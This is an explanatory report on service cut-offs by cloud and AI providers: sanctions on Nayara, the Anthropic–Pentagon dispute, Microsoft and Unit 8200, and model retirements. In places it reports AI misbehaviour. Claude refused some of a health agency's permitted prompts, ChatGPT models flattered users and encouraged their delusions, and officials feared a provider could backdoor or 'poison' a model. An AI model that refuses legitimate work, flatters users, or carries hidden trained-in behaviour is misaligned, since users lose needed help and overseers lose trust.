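Nayara Energy owns an oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. According to S&P Global, the company has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and about 7 per cent of its filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of its response to the war in Ukraine.

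By 28 July Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. According to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara said it could not access its own data, even though it had paid for its licences in full. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to Rediff, an Indian firm, for temporary email. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara argued neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension.

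But EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done there, and Microsoft has subsidiaries and data centres in several member states. An Indian company lost an American product because of an EU decision. A country that checks only the law of its supplier's home country would miss this risk.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, alleging a breach of contract and seeking an interim injunction to restore the services while the dispute continued. According to WorldECR (2025), Microsoft restored them two days after the court issued it notice and before the hearing. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that the court recorded the immediate complaint as resolved, let Nayara come back to court if the problem recurred, and directed Microsoft to address any further concerns.

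Nayara described this as a decision in its favour. The company got its email back, but the court never had to decide whether EU sanctions excused Microsoft from its contract.

The refinery also cut its output that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, rather than to the software suspension.

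### Why suppliers stop more than they must

A supplier usually learns that a customer has been sanctioned by checking its customers' names against the government's list. If it finds a match, its lawyers have to decide which services the law forbids, and they often can't be sure. Sanctions on a prosecutor, for example, do not automatically cover his office, but his staff use the same systems and do some of their work for him.

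It is often rational for a supplier to cut off more service than the law requires, which lawyers call over-compliance. A mailbox brings in a small monthly fee, while American law allows large civil fines even for unintentional violations. A supplier that wrongly cuts off a customer may face a complaint or a lawsuit, but most individuals won't sue Microsoft over an email account.

The law required some of the cut-offs that affected the judges. American companies generally may not serve a person on the list, so Apple probably had little choice about Hohler's account. The reaction of the court's partners is a clearer example of over-compliance. Contractors and non-governmental organisations reduced their work for the court in early 2025, when only Khan was on the list, because they feared becoming targets themselves. The leaders of one organisation stopped answering emails from court officials.

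Companies that American law does not directly bind may share this fear. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, refused new contracts with the court in September 2026, before Washington had sanctioned the court itself, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). Twenty-eight companies reportedly asked the Dutch government and parliament to protect suppliers. This account needs some caution because it comes from an unnamed diplomat speaking to TASS, a Russian state news agency, and Russia has put the court's prosecutor and several judges on trial in their absence. If it is accurate, buying from a European company does not fully protect a customer from American sanctions.

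Nayara's case may also have been over-compliance. Microsoft restored the services within days, although Nayara was still on the EU's sanctions list. Microsoft's lawyers may have found that they had read the rules too broadly. But the company said it was in discussions with the EU, so European officials may have reassured it. It also had a large Indian business to protect.

### What a local court can order

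A court in the customer's country can enforce a contract against a supplier that does business there. It can order the supplier to return data or keep a service running temporarily, and punish a local subsidiary that disobeys. Even a request for an explanation may help, since the prospect of a hearing was apparently enough in Delhi.

The court cannot take a name off another government's list or protect the supplier from penalties abroad. A supplier facing conflicting demands from two countries has to decide which one it would lose less by offending. India is a huge market, and Nayara is important to the country's fuel supply. A clinic in a small country would have much less influence over the same decision.

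The court that can overturn the sanctions behind a software cutoff is usually in the jurisdiction that imposed them. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three ICC judges are suing the American government to overturn both their listings and the executive order. The judges lost their accounts long before any ruling in the case.

The EU could also use its Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids people and companies in the EU to obey the foreign sanctions listed in its annex. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". In 2025, Al-Haq proposed adding Executive Order 14203 to the annex, but acknowledged that governments had rarely applied the statute and interpreted it in different ways. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the European Commission to act before the temporary American licence for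 dealings with the court expires.

On 4 December 2026, European commissioner Michael McGrath still would not say whether the EU would use its Blocking Statute to protect the International Criminal Court from US sanctions. He pointed to a recent notice meant to help European companies continue serving the court, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

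Activating the statute would give a Dutch company a legal reason to keep serving the court, because it would face penalties in Europe if it stopped. The company could still face American sanctions for continuing. The statute also wouldn't bind an American parent company, which may control the software that its European subsidiary sells.

### From email to AI models

The legal duty to comply with sanctions applies to AI in almost the same way, because providing access to a model is a service. A provider can reject a customer's requests as easily as Microsoft can close a mailbox. AI providers also have the same incentive to over-comply, and when a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, the platform's operator has a reason to refuse as well.

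With an AI model, it would be harder to limit the damage to the sanctioned person. Khan's mailbox was in his name, but a ministry's software may send every request through one account, so the provider can't tell whether a sanctioned minister or a junior clerk asked the question. The provider must then either trust the ministry to keep the minister out or cut off the whole ministry. Anthropic faced a similar problem with nationality in June 2026 and switched off its models for all customers.

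Nayara's complaint about its data applies less well to rented AI models, because a ministry can keep most of its documents and logs on its own systems, as Britain's GOV.UK Chat team does with its questions and answers. But if the provider cut it off, the ministry would lose any version of a closed model it had paid to adapt, because the provider holds those weights.

Replacing a model can be faster than replacing email. The court took about a year to move from Microsoft to openDesk, while engineers can sometimes switch a simple assistant to another model in days. But Proton and Outlook can exchange messages because they follow common standards, whereas a substitute model may answer the same question differently, so the ministry has to repeat its tests. A target of American sanctions would also probably lose access to all American providers at once, which rules out many of the strongest substitutes.

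### Countries and owners that AI providers refuse

AI providers also exclude customers that no government has put on a sanctions list. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where they offer their services, and neither list has included China or Russia. The companies choose these countries themselves, although concern about sanctions and export controls probably influences their choices.

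Publishing a list of supported countries doesn't by itself stop people elsewhere from using a model. China was already missing from OpenAI's list in June 2024, when OpenAI warned developers there that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places the next month. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, three Chinese companies with their own models, quickly offered to help those developers switch. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its Azure cloud, so some of the people OpenAI was turning away could still use them.

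Location is also easy to disguise, and a Chinese company can open an office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore began refusing any customer more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported places, no matter where the customer operates. Zhipu again offered to take in the users who had lost access.

The offers show that Chinese companies saw an opportunity, but not how many customers switched. The later growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter is weak evidence of switching, because low prices and better models also attracted users who had never lost access.

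More direct evidence of evasion came in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It said such companies get access to Claude through resellers. Anthropic competes with all three, so it has an interest in accusing them, but it also had little reason to publicize that customers were getting past its rules.

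There is a serious case for the restrictions. Anthropic argues that a company under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if it operates through a foreign subsidiary. A rival can also use a model's answers to train its own model. Unlike the letter that Anthropic received in June 2026, an ownership test is at least public and predictable, so a company can read it before building a product on Claude.

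Ownership only roughly indicates how someone will use a model. The rule treats a Chinese-owned logistics firm in Singapore like a military contractor if both have the same kind of parent company, and the logistics firm's Singaporean employees have no say in who owns it. Country lists exclude independent researchers and critics of a government along with its officials. Well-funded organisations can get around these restrictions by paying resellers or setting up new companies. A student or a small business is more likely to give up, or to rely on a reseller that can read every prompt.

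Nayara would probably fail Anthropic's ownership test, since Hydrocarbon Processing describes it as majority owned by Russian interests. It was able to sue Microsoft because it had a contract and paid-up licences, but a company that an AI provider turns away at the start has no contract or licences to sue over.

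## Provider rules applied to states: Microsoft in Israel and Anthropic at the Pentagon

Cloud and AI companies set rules on how customers may use their services, and armies and ministries accept those rules when they sign a contract. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced one of its rules against an Israeli military unit. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of its rules for the US Defense Department, which then labelled the company a security risk. No government ordered either company to act in these two cases, whereas sanctions had pushed Microsoft to suspend services to Nayara.

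Anthropic's dispute was with its own government, which has far more power over the company than any foreign customer does. Even so, US officials feared what Anthropic could do to a model their military relied on.

### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). They said the agency was storing recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. SC Media adds that the system could reportedly analyse millions of Palestinian calls a day. The Associated Press had also reported that Israel's defence ministry used Azure to translate communications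 and supply AI systems tied to airstrikes.

Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's article, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages. They could not look at what Unit 8200 had stored, because Microsoft had promised its customers not to read their content.

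On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Some news reports went further than Smith and said the review had confirmed the surveillance.

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and the cloud storage and AI services attached to them. It kept doing business with the Israeli military, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. According to *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), an Associated Press report in Manila Bulletin, the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of those. An Israeli security official told the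 AP that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. The claim is plausible given how much of the service continued, though officials have reason to play down a setback.

Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to the cloud of Amazon, a Microsoft competitor, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, and the plan does not prove that Amazon received the recordings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, praised Microsoft's decision and wrote that Amazon had neither acknowledged a request from the group nor told the public anything.

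Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry, but the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive had no contract with the company and no say in its review. Journalists brought their case to Microsoft, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not see. Without those sources, Microsoft's promise of privacy to its customer would probably have kept the surveillance hidden.

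### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts in detail what happened next, most of it undisputed.

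The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's rules was already looser than the public version. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding to. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, with both limits in place.

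That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. Officials now wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

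Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

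Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it within days. These users lost access because of their own government's decision, while Anthropic was still willing to serve them.

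Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans. Its rules could allow an American agency to use Claude to analyse intelligence about people in Kenya or Germany. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance applied to civilians everywhere, so it gave people outside the United States more protection, at least as written.

### Whether Anthropic could switch off a military's model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, explained the government's fears in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data and might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

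Anthropic's main technical evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. He said that once Anthropic has handed over a model to run on the department's systems, it cannot access the model, change it or shut it down. The installed model does not learn or change by itself. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so an update means training a replacement model. The department and its cloud companies test each replacement before approving it.

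Ramasamy also said that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block an answer. The two limits therefore existed only in the contract, and Anthropic might never have known if the department had broken them.

The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that live access to the model was "not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, that is, train it to misbehave in some hidden way.

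Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into deployed models. She also noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic differed from other providers only in that officials said they no longer trusted it.

Anthropic had the better evidence on whether it could switch the model off, and the government did not rebut it. The worry about updates is harder to dismiss, because only the provider can train the next version and tests can miss behaviour that appears in rare circumstances. The department can refuse to install a new version, but then it has to keep using an older model while its rivals adopt newer ones. This problem is a reason to be careful with every closed model, including those of the suppliers Hegseth preferred.

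America's national public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had a weaker arrangement. In 2025 it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The commercial version can have safeguards that intervene during use, which Claude Gov did not have.

A foreign health ministry that rents Claude is in a position more like the disease agency's than the Pentagon's. In June 2026, after the export order, Anthropic showed that it could switch off commercial models within hours. Its evidence about Claude Gov therefore offers little reassurance to a government that sends requests to the provider's live service. That government would need a fixed copy on infrastructure the provider cannot reach, and the right to test and refuse replacements.

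### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objected to being punished under a law designed to stop intentional sabotage.

In the California case, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising them and had not given it a proper chance to respond before they acted. She wrote that the law at issue covers covert acts by an adversary, not open disagreements over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth lacked the authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

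Lin thought the officials' conduct undermined their claim that they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using an early version of Mythos. Lin's ruling left the department free to drop Anthropic by ordinary means, and the company had repeatedly offered to make that easier.

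The Washington appeals court was more willing to defer to the military, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the second label while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

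On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the label, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. Lin had treated unpredictability as a problem with all AI models, but Katsas and Rao were more willing to let the department count it against a supplier it distrusted.

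On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

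By December 2026, Anthropic had won in California and lost in Washington. The second label lets the department keep Claude out of its supply chain unless the full court intervenes. The California win may not last either, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal.

### What the Pentagon could do that other customers cannot

The Defense Department had more protection than almost any other customer. It could test each model, decide when to install it, run it where Anthropic could not see the prompts, and threaten to compel the company to supply its product. Officials were still unwilling to rely on a provider whose judgment differed from theirs.

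The American memo against vendor cut-offs that Just Security cited shows that the wish for independence went beyond this one quarrel. A government can get closer to independence by keeping several suppliers or by controlling the copy of the model it uses.

Hegseth was already counting on other suppliers in February. Having other suppliers makes it easier to withstand a refusal by any one company, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden flaws, since the government cannot fully inspect the other closed models either. Control over the installed copy prevents sudden shutdowns, but the provider still trains the next version.

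A foreign government has fewer options than Washington. It can ban an American model or stop paying for it, but it can't use the Defense Production Act to make an American company keep providing it. Washington can also restrict everyone else's access. Axios pointed out that, after the export order, the US government was treating Anthropic as too dangerous for its own use and the company's newest models as too dangerous for foreigners.

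### Should a company be able to refuse a government?

The case for letting providers limit what governments do with AI has three premises:

1. Some states use AI in ways that violate people's rights.
2. The people harmed often have no vote in the state that is harming them.
3. The provider can refuse to help.

If all three are true, a provider that refuses may protect people whom nobody else in the arrangement has a reason to protect.

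Few people would dispute the first premise in general, but they disagree about who decides whether a particular use crosses the line. The Pentagon wanted to use the law as the standard, so it asked for "all lawful uses". That is reasonable when the law is clear and the people affected can go to court. It is much less reassuring when a technology makes possible something legislators never considered, or when the law gives foreigners little protection.

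The second premise fits the Israeli case well, because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote out the Israeli government that records their calls. It fits Anthropic's surveillance limit badly, because that limit protected Americans, who can vote and lobby Congress. Secrecy weakens this objection, since voters cannot punish a government for a programme they have never heard of. But the surveillance limit still left out the people with the least political power over the US government. The limit on autonomous weapons did more for them, although Anthropic defended it mainly by saying that Claude was unreliable.

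The third premise is only partly true. Microsoft could disable a subscription but could not inspect its contents. Anthropic could decline to supply Claude, but it had no technical means of enforcing its limits on a copy already in use. A refusal by one company also achieves little if another takes the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei wrote to his staff that the safety measures in that deal were "safety theater", though he had an interest in criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer.

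Hegseth objected mainly to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces do. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they can rely on.

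Refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. Anthropic had published its position, and the department had signed a contract that contained the limits. The department could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. Thayer's worry has more force when a customer has built its operations around a model and can't replace it quickly. A refusal then comes close to a veto, especially if the provider adds the rule after the customer becomes dependent.

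Michael described something closer to a veto. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander can't wait for a company's approval during an attack. A fixed rule that both sides know in advance is less intrusive than case-by-case permission, even if the rule is stricter.

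Companies also apply their rules unevenly. Microsoft acted against part of one ministry's service after a major newspaper had exposed it. A similar programme in a country with fewer foreign reporters might have continued. Even when a rule applies to everyone, enforcement depends on what the provider can see and how much attention a case receives. This makes company rules an unreliable protection, but it doesn't make the decision to stop helping Unit 8200 wrong, because acting in one case does some good even if the provider misses others.

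The objection about shareholders is harder to judge from these two cases. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, so keeping its limits was a poor choice if it only wanted that year's profits. A reputation for caution may bring in other customers later. Smith gave employees a commercial reason as well as a moral one, writing that privacy has business value because customers need to trust the service. But the size of Anthropic's estimated loss also shows how much pressure a large government can put on a provider, and a company with less money or conviction might have accepted the Pentagon's terms by the deadline.

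## Model retirements and unannounced updates

A customer is much more likely to lose a model because the provider has released a newer one than because of export orders or sanctions, which are rare. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models that the company shut down between January and November 2026, including Claude Opus 4.1, which had been out for exactly a year.

Providers also change models that stay in service, sometimes without telling anyone, so a ministry can be running a system that behaves differently from the one it tested.

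### Retirement, redirection and changes behind a fixed name

Each request from a customer's software includes a model name. Some names refer to one fixed version, or snapshot, and often include a date. Others, such as those ending in "latest", are aliases, and the provider decides which version each one refers to.

Requests to a retired model version fail, but if the provider redirects the model's name instead, requests still succeed and go to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Facchini reports in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash was less than two months old at the time. According to Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and moved it through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

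A provider can also leave a model unchanged but alter what surrounds it, such as its safety filters, default settings or the machines it runs on. Anthropic did this openly in July 2026, when it brought back Fable 5 with the same weights and a new filter. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's answers, according to Facchini, but it doesn't date the changes.

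Engineers can learn of a redirect from the provider's list of changes, but Google's answers don't show it. If a provider changes a model without changing its name, they may never find out, whether the provider was repairing a server or deliberately adjusting the political views the model expresses.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a main model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. But in October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API in three months. Facchini notes that GPT-4.1 counts as a main model and that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. Mistral also promised six months' notice for one of its models and gave three.

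Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and often gives little more. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would shut down Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually a year after release, so customers who check these dates can plan further ahead than the notice period alone allows.

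Google states no minimum notice period for retiring stable models. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new users a month before the shutdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash got about three and a half months' notice. In September 2026, Google also closed its Gemini 2.5 models to anyone who hadn't already used them, but said it was not retiring them. A ministry with a working Gemini 2.5 assistant could keep using it, but a ministry that had just finished testing one on a colleague's account might have had to start again.

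Cloud platforms set their own retirement dates for the models they host. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch for the OpenAI models it hosts, and reserves the right to an emergency retirement if it finds a security or compliance problem. Amazon kept Claude 3 Haiku available for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. Claude Sonnet 4, which the GOV.UK Chat pilot used, remained available about four months longer on Amazon's platform than on Anthropic's. Anthropic tells cloud customers to look up their models' retirement dates rather than wait for an email.

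### What developers did when their models disappeared

The best evidence about retirements comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each saved change, or "commit", usually has a short message explaining it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched for messages that named a retired model alongside words such as "migrate" or "deprecated", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026.

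Kim then matched the commits to the official announcement and shutdown dates of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two researchers independently read a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62 per cent were real migrations. The others included updates to documentation and to lists of available models. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, and correcting for them raised the share of migrations that came after the shutdown date from 72 to 82 per cent, plus or minus about three points.

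Kim writes in the abstract that these applications had already "started failing", which goes further than the evidence. Among the real migrations after a shutdown, the two readers classed 40 per cent as repairs to a live service, 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 per cent as tidying up. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and only cleaned up the code later. But the search couldn't find projects that broke and nobody fixed.

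Some applications failed without anyone noticing. In 8 per cent of the real migrations, the software had caught the error and returned what looked like an ordinary result, such as an apology or an empty field. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A public assistant that failed this way would be worse than one that went offline, because a citizen could mistake the output for an answer.

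The work of migrating depended heavily on what the developers had built:

| Type of application | Typical files changed | Typical lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to a model | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents before answering | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model with extra training | 14 | 693 |

GOV.UK Chat searches official pages before it answers, so it belongs in the third row. A customer that has paid for extra training is worst off, because that training doesn't carry over to the new model. Counting lines of code also misses most of a government's work, which is checking that the replacement gives correct answers. Few of the developers in Kim's study seem to have checked much, since only 4.5 per cent of the commit messages mentioned a test suite.

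Only 8 per cent of the migrations that named a new model went to a different provider. Another 16 per cent added a second provider and kept the first. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave their provider than other developers. Kim concludes that providers could offer longer notice without losing much, but so few developers switch that providers also lose little by offering short notice.

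Neither a flexible design nor earlier experience made developers more likely to migrate before the shutdown. Among projects that already sent their requests through software that makes it easy to swap models, 70 per cent of migrations still came after the shutdown. The 85 projects that went through at least two retirements were late just as often the second time, although they fixed the problem sooner.

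### Does longer notice help?

Developers were much less often late in the one case in Kim's results where they had a firm year's notice. That case was the Assistants API, OpenAI's set of tools for building chatbots. These are some of the retirements in the data, before the correction for false matches:

| Model or service | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
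| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim used a logistic regression to estimate that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60 per cent. The odds are the share of late migrations divided by the share of timely ones. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period was −1.36.

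Suppose 86 per cent of migrations are late at 60 days, as with Claude 3 Haiku. The prediction for 365 days is then:

1. Odds at 60 days: 0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6.14
2. Change in log notice: ln(365 / 60) ≈ 1.81
3. Effect on the odds: e^(−1.36 × 1.81) ≈ 0.086
4. Odds at 365 days: 6.14 × 0.086 ≈ 0.53
5. Share of late migrations: 0.53 / 1.53 ≈ 35 per cent

The observed share for the Assistants API was 14 per cent, less than half the prediction. The prediction also depends heavily on which data are used. The uncorrected data give a coefficient of −1.52 and a prediction of about 28 per cent. Adding Google's retirements, for which Kim had to guess how much notice Google had actually given, changes the coefficient to −0.95 and raises the prediction to just over 50 per cent.

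None of this proves that longer notice caused the difference. The regression uses thousands of commits, but all commits about the same retirement share the same notice period, so there are effectively only 13 cases to compare. Across these cases, the correlation between notice and lateness just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). All the short notices came from Anthropic and nearly all the long ones from OpenAI, so any other difference between the two companies' customers could produce the same pattern. The only retirement in Kim's results with a firm one-year notice, that of the Assistants API, was unusual because developers had to rewrite their code, which may have made them start early.

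The retirement of GPT-4 Vision is hard to reconcile with the view that six months' notice is enough. A year's notice would still probably help a government more than it would help a hobbyist, because a ministry needs budgets and approvals before it can change anything.

### What providers disclose about updates

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users but that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and date. They scored nine providers on 29 questions about versions, change notices, retirements and safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

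All nine providers offer versioned model names, and eight publish release notes. The notes cover new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only three or four of the nine document changes in behaviour (the paper gives both figures), and two flag changes that affect safety. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one described in the safety report.

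At least one company has solved the technical problem of detecting unannounced updates. Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check later that nothing has changed. The large providers adjust their systems constantly, which may give them reason not to copy this, but they could publish more than they do.

Six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way, which could hinder the independent testing that might otherwise fill the gap. Cohere, which had the second-highest score, has one of the most explicit bans.

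The scores measure what companies publish, not how often they update models silently, so a provider with a poor score may rarely change its models. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence.

### An audit of a model that has since changed

Facchini tested how long an audit stays accurate by running the same test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, when the founders differed only in name and university.

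By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first, and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 was left. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests as the year before, word for word.

Founders from elite universities still got more money, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The 0.30 advantage of founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects found a change that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.005).

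The evidence for any single effect is weaker, because none of the nine changes passed a stricter test that accounts for the small number of names. The 2025 software also didn't record which version the server reported, so the comparison relies on the saved code. Even if the change is real, Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI altered the model or only the system around it.

Every model favoured elite graduates in every run, including those that replaced retired models, but the form of the bias could change. DeepSeek's older model mostly gave elite founders larger sums, while its successor mostly funded them more often. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, but an auditor who checked only the sums would have thought the bias was shrinking.

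New York City requires employers to get a bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. None of the notice periods Facchini found is that long. A government that relied on a similar annual audit could spend months citing results for a model it no longer uses.

### Telling a change from ordinary variation

The most dramatic repeat test was of the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It tested the alias in October 2025 and compared the results with an August test from SpiralBench, an earlier project by one of the paper's authors, that used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouraging delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back.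 In October, the balance had reversed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites this result and notes that a provider can move an alias to a new version. The test is therefore good evidence that an alias is unsafe to build on, but little evidence about dated snapshots. The equivalent GPT-4o alias gave similar results in both tests, so a difference in method is less likely to explain the reversal. OpenAI shut down the GPT-5 alias in July 2026, so nobody can repeat the test.

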